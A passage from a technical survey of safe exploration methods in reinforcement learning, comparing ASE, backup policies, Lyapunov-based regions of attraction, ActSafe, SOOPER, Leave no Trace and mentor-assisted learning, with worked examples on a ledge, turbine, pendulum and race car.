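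If the agent erased its marks whenever its safe set grew, it would get another chance at the highest rope. It would also need a reason to practise on the four-metre rope, which has no reward of its own. Trying to prove every edge pair safe, as Undirected ASE does, would give it that reason but require much more sampling.

### Whether the similarity assumption begs the question

A critic could object that ASE's argument is circular. The agent has to prove that a way back exists, but the designer has already assumed that every truly safe edge pair has one the agent can learn about.

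This is mistaken as an objection to the proof of safety. The assumption is that if an edge pair is returnable, then some way back from it has analogues in the safe set. This does not imply that any particular pair is returnable. ASE uses the assumption only to conclude from an empty sampling list that an edge pair is not returnable. If the assumption is false, the agent may reject a safe pair, but it will not accept a dangerous one.

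The objection has more force against the claim that the agent becomes nearly optimal. The assumption removes the evidence problem by stipulating that whatever the agent needs to know about the way back is available inside the safe set. It still leaves the other two dependences to the algorithm. The agent has to recognise that L1 and L2 are safe together, and it has to find out which pairs to practise, because the assumption guarantees only that some learnable way back exists, not which one.

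Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because nothing an agent observes in the yard can by itself distinguish a harmless ledge from a deadly one. A fairer complaint is that nobody can check this one beforehand. The designer would have to know which pairs are returnable and by what routes, and could then give the agent the return policies directly. The check would also have to cover many safe sets. With 20 separate ledges, any combination of which might already be certified, there are more than a million. Checking becomes manageable only if Z0 already contains an analogue of everything the agent might need, because every larger set then contains it too.

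The agent cannot discover the error afterwards either. Suppose no safe pair resembles (L2,back). The agent then gives up (H,out) whether "back" from L2 is harmless or sometimes ends in the pit, so it observes the same things in both cases. The similarity assumption is false if "back" is harmless, but true if it sometimes ends in the pit, because (H,out) is then not returnable and so needs no analogue.

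Roderick and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that they want the agent to do nearly as well as the best policy in Z_safe, which depends on the true environment rather than on what the agent can prove. If a valuable part of Z_safe has no provable way back, no cautious agent can match a policy that goes there. In their tightrope example, the assumption means that the walker can learn to get back along the real rope by practising on the low one. This is less plausible when getting back takes a skill that the walker can't practise in the safe region, such as recovering from a strong gust.

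### Aiming only at what the agent can certify

Earlier methods did not need such an assumption because their exploration targets were smaller. SafeMDP's target includes only the ground that a rover could certify as safe from its starting set with the given Lipschitz constant and accuracy. If the constant is too pessimistic for the rover to certify a safe valley, the valley is not part of the target, and leaving it unexplored does not count as a failure.

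Murali and colleagues use a similar standard in their 2026 method. Their rover keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic set, much like GoOSE's, and both start as the same known safe seed. The pessimistic set contains what the rover can certify as safe at the time, which may not be everything that is truly safe.

By this standard, the ledge agent with Δ = 0.3 has succeeded, even though it behaves as before and still earns nothing, because ASE's test cannot certify anything beyond Z0. The weaker aim is easier to defend because it assumes nothing about unexplored territory beyond the knowledge the agent uses. But the worse that knowledge is, the less the agent has to do to meet the aim. An agent with no analogies would fully achieve its aim by never leaving the yard, and a designer told only that exploration was complete would not know how much reward the agent had missed.

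The theorem would still fail in some cases if this aim replaced ASE's. The walker who gave up on the eight-metre rope too early could have certified it later, so ASE can fall short of what its own test would eventually allow.

### Relaxing the assumptions since ASE

Methods for random outcomes still tend to start from a safe set. Shinde and colleagues assume an oracle that supplies, at each stage, a larger set of states that are safe in themselves. Their method first removes any state from which the robot cannot return to its initial safe set without leaving the oracle's set. It then removes any state that the robot cannot reach from its current safe set while staying within the states that passed the return test. How far the robot can explore therefore depends on what the oracle supplies. The method does not need ASE's assumption about return paths because the robot already knows the transition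 probabilities.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, departs further by dropping both the initial safe set and the communicating assumption and letting the agent ask for help. The agent begins with no knowledge of the environment, which may have infinitely many states and many irreversible transitions, and nobody resets it. At any step, it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. Regret is how much more reward the mentor would collect than the agent does when both start in the same state. The aim is for both the average regret per step and the rate of asking to go to zero as the run gets longer.

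On the ledge, the agent could ask at H, L1 and L2. If the mentor chooses "out", "back" and "back", three answers replace about 23,500 steps of practice. The agent learns only that the mentor would take these actions, not where they lead. The mentor, instead of the agent, now has to know that the ledge is safe. A mentor who never leaves the yard would keep the agent there too, and the agent would have no regret, because the guarantee compares it with the mentor instead of with the best safe policy.

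The safety guarantee is different too. An early fatal mistake loses reward in proportion to the length of the run, so average regret can go to zero as runs get longer only if the probability of such a mistake does too. In ASE, by contrast, the designer chooses a failure probability δ that covers a single endless run.

An agent with a mentor still needs an assumption about similarity between states. In their earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid both outcomes when the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The later method also assumes "local generalization": what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, less reliably the more they differ.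 The agent asks for help when the current state is unlike any it has seen.

This takes far more steps when states have many dimensions. The bound on total regret grows with the number of steps T roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions. Halving the bound on average regret therefore takes about 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about four million times as many in ten.

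In a finite environment, the agent does not need a measure of similarity, because it can eventually ask about every state. According to Plaut and colleagues, two 2019 papers take this approach, one by Maillard and colleagues and one by Kosoy, and both have regret bounds that grow in proportion to the number of states. Kosoy's agent can also outperform its mentor, becoming optimal in the long run if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

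## Methods that start from a known return policy or a stable region

ASE gives its agent a starting region and leaves it to find the way back from everywhere else. A designer can instead supply the way back before exploration begins, either as a policy that returns the system from trouble or as a region where the system always settles back to a goal. On the ledge, a policy of always choosing "back" would be enough.

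An agent with this instruction has no search problem, because it doesn't have to find a return policy. It also has no mutual dependence to resolve, because whoever gave the instruction has vouched for the whole journey, including any slips. But the evidence problem remains for the new action. The instruction works on L1 and L2 but not in the pit, so the agent still has to know that (H,out) ends on the ledge.

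### Backup policies

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, call such an instruction a backup policy. They had industrial plants in mind, where a controller is often already running. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee to avoid a fatal transition.

The test case is a simulated gas turbine whose combustion chamber hums. At each step the agent raises the fuel supply, a number between 0 and 1, by 0.05, lowers it by 0.05, or keeps it the same. The humming level then becomes 2 × fuel supply × previous humming level, but never less than a fifth of the fuel supply. Loud humming therefore grows when the fuel supply is above 0.5 and dies down when it is below. More fuel raises the reward, louder humming lowers it, and a reward below −1 is fatal.

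With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 1, the reward is about 3.2, well above the best policy's average of 1.17. But the agent can no longer save the turbine. Even if it cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming rises to 1.7, 2.7, 4.1, 5.7, 7.4 and 8.9, and at the sixth step the reward drops to about −1.65.

The agent learns a safety function to recognise such states in time. This function estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took a given action and then followed the backup policy. The agent fits the function to earlier excursions and extrapolates to untried actions.

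Hans and colleagues tested two backup policies. One stood for an existing controller: raise the fuel if it is at 0.4 or below, and lower it otherwise. The agent learned the other from a teacher's record of 324 transitions, using a version of the usual value equation that maximises the worst reward still to come:

Q(s,a) = min_{s′} min[ R(s,a,s′), max_{a′} Q(s′,a′) ].

This equation can have several solutions when actions can lead back to an earlier state, for the same reason that the local safety rule had two solutions on the ledge. Hans and colleagues say only that dynamic programming can find a non-trivial solution.

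Neither exploration run produced a fatal transition, and both covered large parts of the state space. The learned backup policy was less safe than it could have been, so the agent rejected some harmless actions and explored less. One learning method still matched the best policy's average reward using the data from either run.

Hans and colleagues conclude that safe exploration is "essentially solved" given a safety function and a backup policy. This is true only if the safety function is right about untried actions, and they leave estimating its errors to later work. Their method removes the search problem and the mutual dependence, but the evidence problem remains in a less visible form, because the safety function extrapolates to untried actions with no error bound.

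### A region that draws the system back

Berkenkamp and colleagues put a bound on that error. They also ask less of the first policy, which has to work only in a small neighbourhood of the goal. Their method has four ingredients:

- The dynamics f are deterministic and Lipschitz continuous, and so are the policies. Part of f is known from physics, and the rest is an unknown model error.
- A statistical model predicts the next state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state always lies within β·σ(x,u) of the prediction μ(x,u), for every state x, action u and amount of data.
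- Somebody supplies a Lyapunov function v, which is 0 at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl.
- An initial policy π₀ brings the system to the goal from a small set of states around it.

Let V(c) be the set of states where v is at most c. If some policy lowers v at every step throughout V(c), a system that starts in V(c) never leaves it and converges to the goal, so V(c) is a region of attraction.

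A Lyapunov function makes it possible to check single steps instead of whole trajectories. It also removes the mutual dependence, because each state leads only to states with lower values, so no two states' safety proofs can depend on each other.

No v can pass this test on the ledge, though, because the agent may slip from L1 to L2 and then move back to L1, and v cannot fall on both moves. When outcomes are random, v must instead fall on average. The expected number of steps home meets this condition. It is 1.5 from L1 and 2.5 from L2, and after a step from L1 it averages 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, which is one less than before. But calculating these numbers already requires solving the return problem.

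Having a Lyapunov function thus means already knowing a good deal about the way back. Berkenkamp and colleagues admit that such a function is hard to find in general. A mechanical system's energy is a good candidate, and in their experiment they use the expected future cost of a policy, which reinforcement learning computes anyway.

### How the region grows

The agent cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid and leaves a margin for the gaps. Let ρ be the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and let L_v, L_f and L_π be the Lipschitz constants of v, the dynamics and the policy. A grid point x passes if

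v(μ(x,u)) + L_v·β·σ(x,u) < v(x) − [L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v]·ρ, where u = π(x).

The left side is the highest value that v could plausibly have after the step.

Suppose a car is x metres from the middle of its lane and v(x) = x². Within 2 metres of the middle, L_v is 4. If L_f and L_π are both 1 and ρ is 1 centimetre, the margin is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12.

| Distance from the middle | Predicted next distance | Model error | Highest plausible v after the step | Limit | Result |
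|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 0.65 | 0.88 | passes |
| 2 m | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 4.25 | 3.88 | fails |
| 2 m, with more data | 1.5 m | 0.2 m | 3.05 | 3.88 | passes |

The region extends to 2 metres once every grid point closer to the middle also passes. Within about 35 centimetres of the middle, v is below 0.12, so no point there could pass, however much data was collected. The analysis instead assumes the decrease on the starting set, where it relies on π₀.

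The agent then looks for the policy with the largest region it can certify. Inside that region, the agent may try any action that is sure to keep it there, even one the policy would not choose, because the policy can bring it back afterwards. The current policy serves as the backup and improves as the agent learns. Among the permitted state-action pairs, the agent measures the one whose outcome is most uncertain.

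The agent always has a return policy, so the search problem is no longer circular. The agent still has to explore extensively, because it reduces its uncertainty everywhere in the region, whereas ASE aims at one particular path. The evidence problem remains, and the method handles it by assuming continuity, which lets measurements inside the region limit what can happen outside it, much as in the example of the jumping robot in the mud.

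The main theorem also assumes that the unknown part of the dynamics has a bounded RKHS norm, which limits how sharply it can vary. With probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction, and no exploratory action takes the system out of the true region. After a finite number of measurements, the agent has also certified everything that an oracle could certify from the same start if it knew the outcomes in its safe set to within ε. As in SafeMDP, the bound on the number of measurements grows with 1/ε².

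This last part assumes that the agent can reach every state in the region where it wants to measure. A region of attraction guarantees only that the agent can travel towards the goal, whereas in ASE's safe set it can reach any state from any other. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the assumption. Later papers are more critical. *ActSafe* says that the method needs a simulator that can start in any state, and Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, say that it needs a manual reset at every time step. The objection concerns how much the agent explores and does not affect the two safety claims.

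### The pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues tried the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. The motor is weak, so beyond a certain angle the rod falls whatever the agent does. The agent's prior model had too low a mass and no friction. The best policy for that model pushed too weakly and kept the rod up only within a small range of angles and speeds.

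Starting from this policy, the agent trained a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one. The new policy also balanced the rod much better, and the rod never fell during learning.

The program in this experiment lacks some of the theory's guarantees. Finding the best policy exactly is intractable, so the program approximates it and loses the guarantee of full exploration. It also fixes β at 2, as the SafeMDP experiment did, which gives a high probability of safety for each state separately but not for all states together. The method is also limited by its grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, a pendulum, which has two variables, needs 10,000 points, and a robot with ten would need 10²⁰.

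### A budget for harm instead of a way back

*ActSafe* avoids the grid by keeping a set of safe policies instead of a set of safe states. A policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode of T steps is at most a budget d, where costs are separate from rewards.

The designer supplies at least one safe policy. For each policy in the safe set, the agent calculates the highest expected cost under all the models that still fit its data. Lipschitz constants limit how much the cost can change from one policy to a similar one. With a budget of 10, if a policy's worst-case cost is 6, the agent can certify every policy whose cost can differ from it by at most 4. If new data lower the worst-case cost to 4, the permitted difference rises to 6. Because new data can enlarge the safe set in this way, the agent first runs the safe policies from which it expects to learn the most about the dynamics,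 and pursues reward later.

The theorem assumes Lipschitz dynamics and costs, Gaussian noise and a bounded RKHS norm. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs stays within the budget. After enough episodes, the agent's policy is also within ε of the best one it could have certified in a given number of expansions. The bound on the number of episodes needed contains a factor of T⁶, where T is the length of an episode.

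Wendl and colleagues give their agent a single conservative policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, and let it act freely until the budget is in danger. Their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what would follow if the agent took the proposed action and then switched to the conservative policy. It allows the action if

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s,a) < d.

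Suppose the budget is 1, the agent has used 0.3 of it, and γᵗ has fallen to 0.5. An action with Q = 1.2 brings the total to 0.9, so the agent may take it. An action with Q = 1.6 would bring the total to 1.1, so the conservative policy takes over.

The agent plans in a learned model of the environment, where an episode ends as soon as the conservative policy would step in. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would earn, so planning favours safe behaviour that earns more.

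SOOPER's assumptions about noise and smoothness resemble those of *ActSafe*. With probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. A second theorem bounds its total regret over N episodes by a multiple of √N and a term for how much there is to learn. If that term grows slowly enough, the average regret goes to zero, so the agent also performs well while learning, whereas the theorem for *ActSafe* covers only the final policy.

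Neither method guarantees a return, or guarantees, as ASE does, that the agent never takes a dangerous action. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, both theorems allow an average of ten crashes in 1,000 undiscounted episodes, even when the learned model is right. Setting the budget to zero would rarely help, because Gaussian noise has at least a small chance of pushing the system anywhere, so some cost is almost always possible.

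At the end of each episode, someone or something outside the agent returns the system to a starting state, so the agent doesn't have to search for a return path. An agent that walked into the flat with the locked door would do no harm there and would be back on the platform at the start of the next episode. The mutual dependence also disappears, because costs over a fixed number of steps can be calculated backwards from the last step, and discounting has a similar effect on longer runs. Both methods still face the evidence problem, which they again address by assuming smoothness. Wendl and colleagues name learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

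### How the two methods performed

With a Gaussian-process model, *ActSafe* learned to control a pendulum and a cart with a pole in ten episodes each, without incurring any safety cost. A version that ignored its model's uncertainty reached a higher reward but incurred safety costs.

For tasks with camera images, *ActSafe* uses neural networks and is less strict about safety. The agent first collects data for 200,000 steps without penalties for unsafe behaviour, which is less than 5 per cent of the data in the main experiments. Afterwards, the agent violated its constraints much less than earlier methods did, but still occasionally. The warm-up addresses the evidence problem by letting the agent try actions before it knows they are safe, which is tolerable only where a supervisor can limit the damage.

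SOOPER has stronger results. Wendl and colleagues trained conservative policies under altered dynamics in five simulated tasks, then let the agent continue under the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within its budget in all five tasks, and its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of any of the three competing methods that also did. It also stayed within budget when its first policy came from two million recorded transitions and when it worked from images.

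They then ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The first policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice that policy's reward and met its safety constraint throughout. The constraint limits average cost, so the car could have met it and still touched a tyre. Here too the program uses a set of neural networks in place of the theorem's model, so the results support the method more than they confirm the proof.

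### Learning the way back by trying it

Resets take a lot of work outside a simulator because a person usually has to carry them out. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) therefore trains two policies at once. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy then tries to return the system to its starting state.

The agent also uses the reset policy to check each forward action before taking it. It looks at the reset policy's value for that action, Q_reset(s,a), which is the probability of getting back if a successful reset earns 1, anything else earns 0 and there is no discounting. If the value is below a threshold, the agent abandons the attempt and switches to the reset policy. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, a person steps in.

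Learning a value in this way resolves the mutual dependence. On the ledge, the agent could start with a value of 0 for both L1 and L2 and update them in turn. The value of L1 would rise to 0.8, then 0.96, then 0.992, approaching 1, while the values of two locked rooms that lead only to each other would stay at 0. Learning also reduces the search problem, because every excursion ends with an attempt to return, which produces data about the way back from places the agent visits.

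The evidence problem remains because, as Eysenbach and colleagues say, the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. They do not prove that their method is safe. A neural network's value for an unfamiliar state may be badly wrong, so they train several value functions from different initializations and compare them.

Caution can stop an agent from learning. In one of their tests, a cautious agent in a small grid world turned back if any of its value functions fell below the threshold, while a bold one turned back only if all of them did. Only the bold agent explored efficiently. With a high threshold, the cautious agent never solved the task, because every unfamiliar step looked irreversible and it had no way to learn otherwise.

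The method still avoids many manual resets. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 in a grid world reduced their number by 78 per cent. Compared with ordinary training, a running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended with a higher reward, and a robot arm that pushed a puck needed half as many. All of these experiments were in simulation, where falling off the cliff did no damage. Making falls less frequent is not enough for an agent that must never fall.

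### Asking a mentor at each unfamiliar step

A mentor can supply the way back one step at a time. In Plaut and colleagues' method, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action in each state. The agent compares the current state with earlier ones where it asked the mentor because the state was unfamiliar, and where the mentor chose that same action. If the nearest of these is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks at random to train the learning algorithm.

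The rule limits the harm of a wrong proposal. Let μ(s,a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, and let π^m be the mentor's policy. Local generalization, the similarity assumption behind the method, then says that

| μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s′)) | ≤ L·‖s − s′‖.

Copying an answer from a state within ε therefore adds at most L·ε to the risk of that step. A smaller ε reduces this added risk but requires the agent to ask more questions. Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) for a run of T steps in n dimensions, and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, a million steps require about 32,000 questions in one dimension, 100,000 in two and 316,000 in five.

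The agent does not need to know L or be given a number like ASE's Δ, because it only has to measure which earlier state is nearest. But the bound on the risk depends on L, so nobody can say how large the risk is in a particular case without knowing L.

When the agent asks its mentor, none of the three dependences applies. The agent doesn't have to prove anything about sets of pairs, know where the action leads, or choose samples. Between questions, it again relies on similarity in place of the missing evidence. The method doesn't require a way back, so the agent can follow its mentor in taking an action that is good but irreversible.

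However, the mentor has to be available when the agent is unsure. If the mentor tells the agent to step onto the ledge and then leaves, the agent may be on L1 with nobody to ask. Plaut and colleagues suggest settings where a person is already present, such as a surgeon supervising a surgical robot. With a race car whose controller acts 60 times a second, the mentor would have only about 17 milliseconds to answer.

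### Who certifies the first policy

| Method | What somebody supplies | How the agent gets back | What the theory promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans and colleagues | a backup policy, or a teacher's record | the backup policy | no error bound |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | a local policy, a Lyapunov function, Lipschitz constants | the current policy | the system stays in the region and can converge to the goal |
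| *ActSafe* | at least one safe policy, smoothness bounds | a reset | expected cost within a budget |
| Wendl and colleagues | one conservative policy, smoothness bounds | a reset | expected cost within a budget |
| Eysenbach and colleagues | a reward for resetting, a person on call | a learned policy, or the person | nothing |
| Plaut and colleagues | a mentor | no return required | nearly the mentor's performance |

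A sceptic could say that the second column still contains the original problem, because someone other than the agent has had to prove that a way back exists. Berkenkamp and colleagues themselves make this objection to earlier methods that assumed a backup policy safe everywhere, since it is unclear how anyone would find one.

The usual argument for these methods is that one modest policy is easier to certify than a whole environment. Counting state-action pairs partly supports this. In an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a fixed policy uses at most 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs, and fewer if it keeps to a small region. Engineers can also design a local policy from an approximate model, because such models are usually accurate near the point they were made for. Berkenkamp's pendulum started with such a policy, designed from a model with the wrong mass and no friction.

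An initial policy known to be safe only in a small region does not show that the agent can act safely outside it. The smaller that region, the more a method must rely on smoothness assumptions to certify other states. In Berkenkamp's method, nearly every guarantee beyond the starting set depends on these assumptions, and a Lipschitz constant that is too low can be as dangerous as a Δ that is too low.

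Wendl and colleagues' theorem requires that, from every state, including those nobody has visited, the conservative policy incur no more expected cost than the best policy that respects the budget. They propose training such a policy against every model within a known distance of the simulator, but someone again has to get that distance right.

Testing a return policy provides limited assurance. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. The runs also have to start from the kind of state in which an exploring agent will use the policy. In the turbine example, the existing controller moves the fuel supply to between 0.40 and 0.45 and holds it there. Years of faultless operation would not show whether it can recover from a fuel supply of 0.8, where an exploring agent would need it.

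The defence is therefore strongest for systems such as the pendulum, where physics supplies both a local controller and a reason to expect smooth behaviour nearby. It is weaker where one more step can lead to a very different outcome, as at the edge of the ledge. The race car shows that a policy from a simulator can be good enough on a real machine, at least when a failed run ends in a collision with tyres and someone can return the car to the start.
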